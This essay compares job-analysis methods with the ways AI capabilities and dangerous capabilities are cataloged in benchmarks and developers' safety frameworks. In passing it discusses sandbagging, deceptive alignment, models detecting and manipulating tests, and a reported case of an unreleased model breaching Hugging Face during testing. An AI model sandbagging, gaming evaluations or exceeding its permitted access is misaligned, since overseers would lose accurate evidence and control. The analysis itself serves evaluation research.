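The O*NET program is considering a closer link to its own descriptors. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) argue in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* that research on AI and jobs uses O*NET's data (16 of the 19 main studies they reviewed did) but takes very little account of how psychologists analyze jobs. They also doubt that expert panels can do what Dorsey and Oppler wanted. An experienced nurse may know little about AI, and an AI researcher little about nursing. Averaging their ratings evens out individual quirks but doesn't fill in what neither of them knows. Putka and colleagues propose that several language models do the rating instead. The models would judge, among other things,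 whether current AI can show the level of each O*NET skill that an occupation needs. These ratings would be much cheaper to update, but they would still be opinions about performance, so Dorsey and Oppler's warning applies to them too.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, tests performance on work tasks directly, without a list of abilities. OpenAI took the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output and used O*NET's task descriptions to select 44 occupations in them whose work is done mainly on a computer. Experienced professionals then turned pieces of their own work into test tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and included any files the worker would have needed. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and say whether one is better or the two are equally good. The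 headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

This is close to McClelland's criterion sampling and has the same appeal as a driving test. The categories are occupations, so nobody has to infer a hidden ability to justify them. But evaluators have no principled way to use a system's score on lawyers' tasks to predict its score for an occupation outside the 44, and they can't tell from a bad score what went wrong. Burnell and colleagues see such end-to-end tests as a complement to cognitive tests. A company needs end-to-end tests to decide whether to use a system, while cognitive tests can help the system's developers find out why it failed.

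### Lists that start from test questions

Evaluators already have hundreds of thousands of benchmark questions, and some researchers would rather relabel those than write new ones. Zhou and colleagues' *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) takes this approach with ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Experts write a rubric for each capability that describes low, medium and high demands on it, and a language model then applies the rubrics to every question. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that the result is a profile of what a fully competent solver would need to answer each question.

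The profiles show what a benchmark with "reasoning" in its name actually demands, and they let researchers compare questions from different benchmarks. Researchers can also use the profiles to test the list itself, by training a program to predict from a question's demands whether a particular system will get it right. If the categories had nothing to do with performance, the predictions would be poor. Accurate predictions are better support for the list than a panel's approval, though both the predictions and the outcomes come from benchmarks.

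In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to connect this method with jobs. They compare an ordinary benchmark score to knowing that a high jumper cleared 85 percent of her jumps, which is not very informative unless we also know how high the bar was.

They began with 18 capabilities from psychology and cognitive science, choosing ones that matter for work in general over specialist skills. Four were kinds of memory (for events, facts, skills and planned actions), and four were forms of mental control, including working memory and attention. Another four concerned objects and space, including object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The other six were language, two social capabilities, and three general ones, including causal reasoning.

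OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each rated how much about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks required each of 18 capabilities, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (needed at a very high level). The two models' ratings had almost no relationship for "attention and inhibitory control" and "prospective memory" (remembering to do what one had planned). Prunty and colleagues dropped both. For the other 16 capabilities, the rank correlations between the models' ratings ranged from .38 to .81.

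They then merged capabilities that the same questions tended to require, which left eight. They estimated each system's level on these eight capabilities for six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI. To do this, they used each system's right and wrong answers in a statistical model in which success depends on how far the system's capabilities exceed the question's demands. The last column of the table shows the average estimate for the six systems, on a logarithmic scale.

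| Final dimension | Merged from | Questions that need it | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | – | 99% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind; emotion perception and empathy | 42% | 4.08 |
| Language | – | 100% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | Working memory; cognitive flexibility; metacognition; pattern recognition | 100% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (events) | – | 50% | 3.23 |
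| Action planning and simulation | Planning; procedural memory; mental simulation; spatial reasoning | 94% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning; recognizing what things can be used for | 92% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | – | 36% | 0.29 |

The six profiles had much the same shape. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system overall, stood out mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37.

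A capability could drop out of this list for reasons unrelated to its importance. In a linkage study, the analyst removes an attribute when experts see no important task that needs it. Attention and prospective memory, however, were removed from this list because two language models gave conflicting ratings of how much a question requires them. Burnell and colleagues include both, and prospective memory matters to anyone who relies on an AI agent to run a final check it planned earlier.

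Merging capabilities is open to a similar objection. Prunty and colleagues combined planning with procedural memory because the same questions require both, not because systems that are good at one are good at the other. They acknowledge that this overlap need not mean the capabilities are alike. Working memory and metacognition share a score for the same reason, so a system could be strong in working memory and poor in metacognition without the profile showing it.

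Gemini 3 Flash is also both one of the two raters and one of the six systems under test. Prunty and colleagues answer the general worry about circularity by pointing out that a rater only applies rubrics written by people. That seems a reasonable answer to concerns about a model favoring itself, but it is less reassuring about blind spots. A model that fails to detect when a question depends on keeping track of a hidden object might both rate the question too low and get it wrong.

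To check the estimation, Prunty and colleagues simulated answers from 20 artificial agents with known capabilities and tried to recover those capabilities from the answers. The true and recovered values correlated between .76 and .92 on each of the eight dimensions. But the simulated agents obeyed the statistical model's assumptions, including the one about how capabilities combine, so the test shows only that the calculation works if those assumptions are true, as Prunty and colleagues acknowledge. They did not compare any profile with a system's success at real work.

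### The shared human core

Prunty and colleagues chose basic capabilities because occupational lists tend to leave them out. Employers look for what distinguishes one applicant from another, and they can assume that every applicant recognizes objects, follows a conversation and remembers what happened the day before. O*NET's list of skills reflects this. Evaluators can't make the same assumption about an AI system, so if they copy an occupational list, they may leave out the abilities that the system lacks.

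The occupational procedure loses these abilities at two steps, when people suggest candidate abilities and when the employer decides what to test. The linkage question, which comes between them, is sound. In the example of the software maintainer, no expert proposed "remembers in the afternoon what she decided in the morning." If one had, all ten would presumably have said that every task needed it, and it would have passed the linkage test with the highest score in the table. The analyst would then have left it out of the hiring test, since every applicant has it.

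The objection is also weaker against the abilities that O*NET took from Fleishman, which include plain ones such as written comprehension and have scales that start low. Prunty and colleagues grant that Fleishman's list comes closest to what they need, though it includes many physical abilities that don't apply to most AI. Dorsey and Oppler had also noticed that O*NET omits the "activities of daily living," such as dressing, shopping for groceries and getting to work, which the US Social Security Administration considers when deciding whether a person with a disability can work. They suggested adding these from other sources.

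Some evidence suggests that the missing abilities are a practical problem. The clearest is GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. A person with that score could do hardly any job, yet no job advertisement mentions the ability. Object permanence, at the bottom of the Prunty table, looks like another case, but the evidence is weaker because the benchmarks are mostly text and the statistical model had trouble telling object permanence apart from other capabilities. Prunty and colleagues also say that a given level of demand on one capability is not equivalent to the same level on another, so it is risky to read 0.29 against 5.59 as a measured difference. The raw results show a smaller gap in the same direction, with the six systems correctly answering 46 percent of the questions that need object permanence and 65 percent of those that need social cognition.

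Adding basic abilities to the list does not solve the problem if people then have to say which ones matter. Prunty and colleagues asked workers in six broad fields, from warehousing to programming, to do this. They collected 539 responses from partner companies and an online panel, and kept 410 after checking for completeness and attention. Each worker chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 adapted from O*NET. After a short lesson and quiz on the 18 capabilities, they designed a "robot helper" for each activity by picking five capabilities and dividing 100 points among them.

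Workers in different fields gave similar answers. For nearly every activity, they gave the most points to planning, working memory, language, and memory for facts and for skills, adding social capabilities for customer work and spatial reasoning for warehouses. The company and online samples gave similar profiles, so the pattern is probably not due to how the workers were recruited. When Prunty and colleagues combined the workers' points with the AI profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities.

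However, workers seldom picked object permanence. Suitability is an average of a system's capability scores weighted by those points, so the capability on which the six systems scored lowest had very little effect on the result. The workers had taken object permanence for granted, just as employers do. Prunty and colleagues attribute this to the limits of introspection and to the rule that allowed only five choices. They would prefer to have raters apply the demand rubrics to the work itself, so that someone has to consider every capability, including those that seem too obvious to mention.

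Even a complete account of what a task requires of a person may not apply to a machine. Human programmers rely on planning and practiced skill, while an AI system may produce the same code by matching patterns it has seen before. Developers can also use external software to make up for an ability a model lacks. For example, a program that keeps a record of everything in a warehouse can give a model that consults it something like object permanence. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition are irrelevant to AI, and that AI will develop capabilities that people don't have. A system that lacks part of the shared core may therefore still succeed at work for which people use that part, and evaluators can find out only by testing the system on that work.

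Whole tasks like GDPval's have an advantage here, because a missing ability can spoil the product even if no one has named it. But they also miss some of the core. Each task comes with clear instructions and the relevant files, so the model never has to remember last month's meeting or notice that a colleague has gone quiet. Flanagan's critical incidents could help fill that gap if evaluators collected them from AI systems at work. Reports about human pilots and clerks will rarely mention a failure that no human would make, but someone who watches an agent redo a job it finished the day before can record the failure without having a category for it.

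## From a feared harm to a list of dangerous capabilities

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether someone could use it to cause a disaster, and whether the model might cause one by itself. It can't learn this from a profile of memory, reasoning and attention, so evaluators make a separate list of dangerous capabilities. They start from the disaster and work back to the abilities that would make it possible. Competency modelers also work backward when they start from the sales growth that executives want.

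Developers publish these lists in safety policies, along with what they plan to do when a model reaches a given level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Three of the main policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The European Union also has a list in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) concerns only the most advanced models.

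### Working back from the harm

Telephone fraud is too small a harm for any of these policies, but it makes a simple example. Suppose a government fears that criminals will use AI to defraud pensioners by phone across the country. Its analysts first write a threat model, in which a gang needs phone numbers, callers who can win a stranger's trust, and bank accounts to receive the money. They then ask which of these limits the gang today. Phone numbers are cheap, but good callers are hard to find, and each can talk to only one victim at a time. The dangerous capability is therefore holding a convincing phone conversation without human help. To test for it, the analysts could have a model and a human actor call volunteers.

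The government could not predict the amount of fraud from a high score on that test. If the gang can only find enough accounts for a hundred thefts a month, a thousand tireless callers will not add many more. Removing one limit often exposes another, so the analysts have to look at the whole chain of steps, not only the one a model is good at.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is an unusually explicit example of this reasoning. The table compares it with the steps of a job analysis.

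| Step | Counterpart in job analysis | Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Choose the job | An event as bad as COVID-19 or worse |
| Write the threat model | List the tasks | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs develops and uses a new weapon |
| Find what limits the attacker | Rate the tasks for importance | The team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
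| Name the capability | Link KSAOs to tasks | Standing in for that specialist |
| Design a test | Build the hiring test | Left open |

The two procedures differ most in the middle step, when the analyst chooses which tasks to keep. A job analyst keeps every important task, even if many people can do it, while a threat modeler keeps only the steps that hold the attacker back. Those steps depend on who the attacker is. Lack of basic laboratory training might stop an undergraduate but not a team of people with doctorates. Anthropic accordingly has a separate threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known types of weapon. A developer that considers only one type of attacker could overlook an important limit that a model removes for another.

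### Which links are on record

In the example of the software maintainer, a critic could look up how many of the ten experts linked each skill to each task. AI developers publish less than that, though OpenAI comes closest to a linkage table. For each main category, its framework lists the capability threshold, the harm that could follow and the safeguards it would require. OpenAI also outlines a biological weapons test that covers the sensitive information needed at each of five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the threat models, but the framework contains only the threat models' conclusions.

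Google explains its method most clearly. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each critical level as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to follow one of them. But the published levels do not name those capabilities. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm "at severe scale," which only restates the harm. The weapons level depends on "reference scenarios" that the framework does not describe. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

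Anthropic names the attacker and the barrier, but its policy gives no evidence for the company's claim that scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons. The company also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In job analysis terms, it has named the KSAO and the task but has not published the experts' ratings or settled on the test.

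Some of this reticence is justified, because a detailed account of what stops people from making a weapon would help anyone trying to make one. But a developer could report how many experts judged a threat model, whether they worked independently and how often they disagreed, without revealing any of those details. It could also share the full reasoning with a trusted outside reviewer.

Google's term "minimal set" implies that, as with a linkage in job analysis, each capability in the set is necessary for a path to harm. A model that lacks one of them should be unable to follow that path. Google relies on this when it treats the risk from a model below all of Google's capability levels as acceptable. That conclusion depends on the quality of the list of paths, just as the maintainers' table depended on the quality of its list of tasks.

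OpenAI and Anthropic mostly ask whether a model would let people do something they could not do otherwise. That requires a baseline, and the companies have chosen different ones. For weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the example of a world with the best AI models of 2023. Google compares the model with a world without generative AI. Fixing the baseline in the past is sensible because, if developers compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a large danger without any single model seeming to add much.

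### Deciding which harms to track

OpenAI has five criteria for putting a capability on its main list, the "tracked categories." There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be "net new," meaning that nobody could cause it on that scale, at that cost or with those people without advanced AI. Lastly, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

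The "net new" criterion works rather like the linkage question, because it removes harms that don't require AI. The requirement that a capability be measurable is harder to justify. A job analyst decides whether a skill matters before asking whether a test for it exists. If experts said that air traffic controllers needed to stay calm in an emergency, an employer without a good test of calmness would still have reason to develop one.

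OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows the effect. In 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a second list, the research categories, for abilities that do not yet meet all five criteria. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that builders also face physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material. The physical barriers affect how much a model could add to the danger, but the need for a classified setting affects how much OpenAI can find out. Keeping a research list is a reasonable compromise, as long as readers don't assume that a capability on it would do less harm.

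Anthropic makes a similar choice within one of its categories. Its threshold for automated research covers fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries, including energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, the company evaluates only AI research. It says AI research is easier to assess than the other fields, and that rapid progress in AI could soon lead to the other threats.

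### The four lists

Early lists consisted mostly of abilities. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues named nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, political strategy, long-term planning and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself) and reasoning about itself. They found no strong dangerous capabilities. Since then, the developers have organized their lists more around particular disasters, and political strategy is not a category of its own on any of the current four:

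| Category | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 | *Safety and Security Chapter*, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No threshold | Yes, with chemical and biological | Yes, with chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
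| Faster AI research | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Part of loss of control |
| AI acting against its operators' wishes | Four research categories | Yes | Yes, with AI research | Yes, as loss of control |
| Manipulating people | No category | No threshold | Yes, as exploratory | Yes |

All four cover chemical and biological weapons, and all four deal in some way with AI that speeds up its own development or escapes human control. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the overlap probably comes from borrowing, as with the lists of workplace competencies that all contained "teamwork." OpenAI says an earlier Meta framework helped inform its five criteria. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, company frameworks like these have also served as a foundation for regulation, including the EU's AI Act.

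OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, while Google added one for manipulation. Neither company claims that the other is wrong about what models can do. OpenAI decided that the risks of persuasion do not meet its definition of severe harm and mostly need society-wide solutions. Google has a level for models that could change people's beliefs and behavior enough to cause severe harm in high-stakes situations, but it calls the research "nascent" and the level exploratory.

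OpenAI now has a second list, which does include manipulation. The company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with laws in California and the EU. The main risks in it are cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four that the EU's code specifies. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI can count manipulation as a serious risk in one document and leave it out of the other because the two have different purposes and standards for inclusion.

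Anthropic's policy may lack a cyber threshold for a similar reason. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems," and deals with others elsewhere, for example in its rules for users. OpenAI does have cyber thresholds, and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in some internal activities with its Astra model because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. A missing category is therefore not evidence that a developer considers the risk small, and anyone comparing two models by their developers' reports first has to check that both developers looked for the same capabilities.

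The developers change their lists often and usually give a reason. Google DeepMind (2024) began with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google DeepMind (2025) added protocols for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain the changes that came later that year, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of its own revisions. These are some of the main changes:

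| Developer and date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dropped persuasion | Does not fit the definition of severe harm |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Split "model autonomy" into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and replication | Self-improvement is a distinct risk with its own tests; threat models for the others are immature |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Split its threshold for AI research in two | To clarify which abilities require stronger safeguards |
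| Anthropic, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons | "To better track the threat model of concern" |
| Flynn and colleagues, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation | Puts into practice research on how generative AI manipulates people |
| Flynn and colleagues, April 2026 | Added lower "tracked" levels | To notice less extreme risks sooner |

Most of these reasons concern the threat model or the tests, which is encouraging because an analyst would cite the same kinds of reasons when correcting a linkage table. But OpenAI and Google reached opposite conclusions about whether to separate AI research from autonomy and misalignment. OpenAI divided its autonomy category partly because the parts need different evaluations. Google combined misalignment with AI research in 2026. Flynn and colleagues had already connected the two, arguing that companies would probably use a model that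 is good at AI research to develop more AI, and that a misaligned model could do harm there. OpenAI grouped capabilities by how they are tested, and Google by where the harm would occur. Both approaches are sensible, but they will produce different reports about the same model.

### Subjects, abilities, outcomes and dispositions

These categories are not all the same kind of thing, although people call them all capabilities. Biology is a subject, whereas persuasion is an ability that people can use on any subject, from vaccination to car sales. OpenAI defines its biological and chemical category as the ability to speed up research and give more people access to it. This definition also covers legitimate research, and only the thresholds restrict the category to weapons.

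Faster AI research is an outcome. A model reaches Google's first level in this category when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. An evaluator cannot determine that with an exam, because it depends on what the company has done with the model. Google therefore lets its assessors use evidence about its own research progress as well as tests. Progress might also speed up because a company has hired more researchers or bought more chips, so Anthropic's version of the threshold depends on whether automation could plausibly be responsible for much of the acceleration.

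When evaluators use "deception" to mean a tendency to deceive, they are describing a disposition rather than a capability. Anthropic's category for misaligned AI also depends on the model's circumstances. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. A model could cross that threshold without gaining any new capability if the company gave it access to the computers that train its successor. Anthropic acknowledges the difference by heading the column "capability or usage threshold."

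An employer would have the same difficulty with a list that read "chemistry, persuasion, higher sales, honesty." An exam might measure knowledge of chemistry, but sales figures depend on the product and the economy, and few people who steal would admit it on an honesty test. All four items could belong on the list, but it would be a mistake to score them in the same way and compare the numbers.

### What a system can do and what it will do

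Work psychologists have long separated what people can do from what they will do. A shop assistant may know exactly how to process a refund and still be rude to customers who ask for one, and more training in refunds will not fix that. In the 1980s the US Army's Project A, a large study of how to select and assign soldiers, found that tests of mental ability best predicted technical skill, while measures of temperament did better at predicting discipline. In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' speed in a timed test with their speed on ordinary days and found that the two were only weakly related.

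A test of ability should therefore get people to do their best on a set task. An employer who wants to learn what they usually do has to watch them for longer, preferably after they have stopped thinking about being watched. Inability and misconduct also need different remedies, such as lessons for someone who cannot count change and supervision or another job for someone who can count it but steals some.

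With AI, the evidence that matters depends on who intends the harm. In misuse, the attacker does, and the model only has to be able to help. The model's tendency to refuse is a safeguard that the attacker will try to get around, so OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. For a model to sabotage its developer's work, it must be able to do so and also be inclined to, because of either its goals or a flaw in its training.

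A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability or because it lacks the propensity to use it harmfully. Anthropic expects such an argument to draw on both evidence that its models cannot carry out unnoticed sabotage and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive. Google defines its "stealth and situational awareness" level by ability alone, but may accept a model that has reached it if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The EU's *Safety and Security Chapter* lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk. Shevlane and colleagues made the same distinction in 2023, when they proposed one set of evaluations for what a model could do and another for whether it would use its abilities to cause harm.

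OpenAI combines ability and propensity in some of its research categories. For example, it defines sandbagging as the "ability and propensity" to perform very differently in a test than in real use. This makes some sense, because a model that could sandbag but never does will not spoil any tests. But if evaluators find no sandbagging, they can't tell from the combined category whether the model couldn't do it or merely didn't. This matters because a more capable successor might acquire the ability, and further training might change the inclination.

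The comparison with workers is limited because a model's behavior can change with a new instruction or a little more training, whereas an employer can usually assume that someone who has been honest for ten years will stay honest. Unlike employers, evaluators can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times and vary one detail at a time. This is less useful if the model can recognize a test, and Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Good behavior in an evaluation would then show how the model acts when it knows it is being tested, just as the cashier's speed showed how fast she worked when she knew she was being timed.

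A recent incident shows why evaluators need both kinds of evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model's behavior because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach was one of two events that led OpenAI to announce in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The other was the finding about Astra, a different model.

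### Why evaluators start from harm

A job analyst can observe a software maintainer for a week, but not terrorists who build biological weapons, because there are very few of them and they work in secret. Some harms, such as AI taking over its developers' research and undermining their control, have no past cases. OpenAI makes this point about safeguards, saying that experience is valuable for known risks but developers may also have to guard against harms that have never occurred. When experts can't observe cases, they have to reason from scenarios, as the US foreign service officers did when they revised their competency model for several possible futures.

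Starting from harm also keeps the list short. A committee deciding whether to release a model has few choices, such as releasing it, adding safeguards or waiting. OpenAI specifies safeguards for models that reach a threshold in each of its three tracked categories. If the committee learned instead that a model was strong in episodic memory and weak in object permanence, it would still have to work out what that meant for public safety.

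Google says that assessing risk will necessarily involve general abilities that cut across its categories, including reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding. A table linking such abilities to the steps in each threat model would be useful because an improvement in planning, for example, might bring a model closer to several thresholds at once. Evaluators could also check the table when a model scores low on a dangerous-capability test but has most of the abilities that the feared task requires.

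A short list can miss harms that nobody thought of. Signatories of the EU's code must therefore look for serious risks beyond the four it specifies, and Google says it continues to assess whether to add new areas. Evidence from incidents can help identify missing harms, as critical incidents do in job analysis. Security firms regularly investigate real break-ins, and since the Hugging Face breach OpenAI has had one of its own to study. Analysts of cyber risk can therefore check their threat models against what attackers and AI systems have done, whereas analysts of novel biological weapons still depend mostly on experts' judgment.

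## How fine to cut the categories

Google's safety policy has one category for cyberattacks. It could have had separate categories for finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and moving through a network unnoticed, and an evaluator could split each of those again. The breadth of a taxonomy's categories is called its granularity, and neither a theory of the mind nor a threat model determines how broad they should be.

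### Fidelity and generality

A broader description applies to more jobs but is less informative about each one. Dorsey and Oppler call this a trade-off between fidelity and generalizability. For example, an AI system's ability to match invoices with delivery notes matters to a company that employs clerks but not to a hospital ward. Both might be interested in a system that is good at "processing information", but neither would know which work to hand over.

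O*NET describes work at four levels, each nested in the next. These are O*NET's current counts, with examples that illustrate the levels but do not follow its wording:

| Level | Number | Example from software maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | More than 19,000 | Correct an error in a program and test it again |
| Detailed work activities | More than 2,000 | Solve software problems |
| Intermediate work activities | 325 | Solve computer problems |
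| Generalized work activities | 41 | Work with computers |

Each generalized activity includes more than 450 tasks on average, so a single rating for "working with computers" covers a great deal of dissimilar work. (Dorsey and Oppler give 23 generalized activities, which looks like a mistake, because 23 is also their number of job families.)

Exam questions divide work more finely than tasks do, so rating AI on them takes more judgments. Dorsey and Oppler's total of 160,000 judgments for the whole economy assumes that every occupation has an exam like the one for human resources staff, with 96 questions on knowledge and 64 on how to handle a situation. Almost none of those judgments would carry over to another occupation. Rating AI on the generalized activities would take only 41 judgments, but the experts might disagree about what they were judging.

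Sampling occupations reduces the work, but Dorsey and Oppler think descriptors shared by all occupations better support claims about a whole economy. They doubt anyone can determine the right level in advance, because it depends on how people will use the information.

The right level of detail can also change as work changes. According to O*NET's *What's New?* page, the program regrouped its content model into three parts (worker, job and market) in May 2026. It also plans to expand its list of working conditions from 57 entries to 81 to cover topics such as remote work and electronic monitoring.

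### What employers do

*Review and Assessment of Personnel Competencies and Job Description Models and Methods* (Belanich, Moses and Lall, 2016) is an Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) study of how organizations use competencies. IDA, which does research for the US government, interviewed people in military, civilian and private organizations and read the organizations' documents. The competencies varied in detail both between organizations and within them. Some were as specific as "analyze product sales data across store locations using MS Excel" and others as general as "communicate clearly", and organizations used both kinds without marking the difference.

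Belanich and colleagues do not think any level of detail is right for every purpose. Specific competencies are a good basis for a training course, and general ones may be better for managing a large workforce. However, two organizations' lists are hard to compare without a common standard. They suggest asking whether a competency would fill a book or only a chapter, and whether it would take weeks or a few hours to teach.

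The US State Department uses several levels of detail at once. It has six broad requirements for foreign service officers, such as leadership and communication, and divides each into four to seven more specific ones, with separate descriptions for junior, mid-level and senior staff. The broad requirements reflect the department's strategy, and its training institute uses the specific ones to write courses.

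The Defense Department's readiness reports show the problem with having only the broad level. They rate a military unit on the tasks it must be able to perform but have no direct link to the skills of the people in it. A unit rated "not ready" might need to improve a few key positions, or it might be so short of people that it needs months to recover. Both units would get the same rating, even though a commander would respond to them very differently.

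Campion and colleagues recommend about 12 competencies, each described in half a page to a page, and usually no more than two levels. They prefer this to a long list of brief descriptors. Boeing allowed each job family up to 12 general competencies and 12 technical ones, and Microsoft used 8 to 14 for each role. Campion and colleagues acknowledge that their advice comes from experience, not experiments, and that there is no ideal number. Detail helps an employer show that a hiring test relates to the job, but managers have to remember the competencies to use them.

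The limit of 12 therefore reflects what a busy manager can keep in mind, not how many abilities people have. An AI evaluator has reason to keep to that limit in a report's summary, but the underlying database can hold thousands of narrower results.

### How many dimensions the scores support

Evaluators might hope to use test results to decide how many categories they need. If every model that is good at law is also good at coding, separate scores for the two don't add much.

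Factor analysis, which Fleishman used to group human abilities, is the usual way to check whether categories are distinct. Suppose a group of models takes two coding tests and two law tests. If models that do well on one coding test also do well on the other, and the same is true of the law tests, but coding scores don't predict law scores, then two factors summarize the results. A researcher would probably name them "coding" and "law". If the same models did best on all four tests, one factor would be enough. The calculation uses only the correlations between test scores, so the names are the researcher's interpretation.

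Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep, since even random numbers produce a few weak ones. A common method, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarizes the early studies of language models. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and three colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. The average correlation between pairs of tests was .73, and the factor correlated at about .6 with the number of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size.

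Most later studies have also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten common benchmarks. Even within creativity, *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor explained 81.5 percent of the variation among 83 models. The comparable figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40 to 60 percent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

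How closely benchmark scores correlate depends surprisingly little on the usual subject labels. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of .79 between those in the same category and .68 between those in different ones.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though most models had scores on only some of them. Two numbers per model were enough to reproduce most of the pattern in the scores. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, their program could estimate its other published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the other benchmarks are still needed, because a test can also show where a model fails.

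The number of factors depends partly on the rule for keeping them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and kept eight factors under a more permissive rule than parallel analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) studied 19 kinds of task. One factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared, but five still qualified under parallel analysis.

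Zhu's own results show that the answer can also depend on how the factors will be used. Zhu analyzed 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different effort settings, on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work or multistep tool use. Parallel analysis found only one factor, so the four did not form a separate group. Zhu then hid each benchmark in turn and predicted it from the others. For the four work benchmarks, three factors explained 81 percent of the variation, compared with 77 percent for a simple average. A different family of prediction methods reversed this result, but those methods were less accurate overall. One score therefore seems good enough for a rough ranking of models, but several might slightly improve predictions of performance on a particular kind of work.

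### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes the single factor is real and combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI uses a technique from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams, as long as enough students took more than one. A plain average would not work because nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and a benchmark that was hard in 2023 may be trivial now.

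In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. They determine the expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

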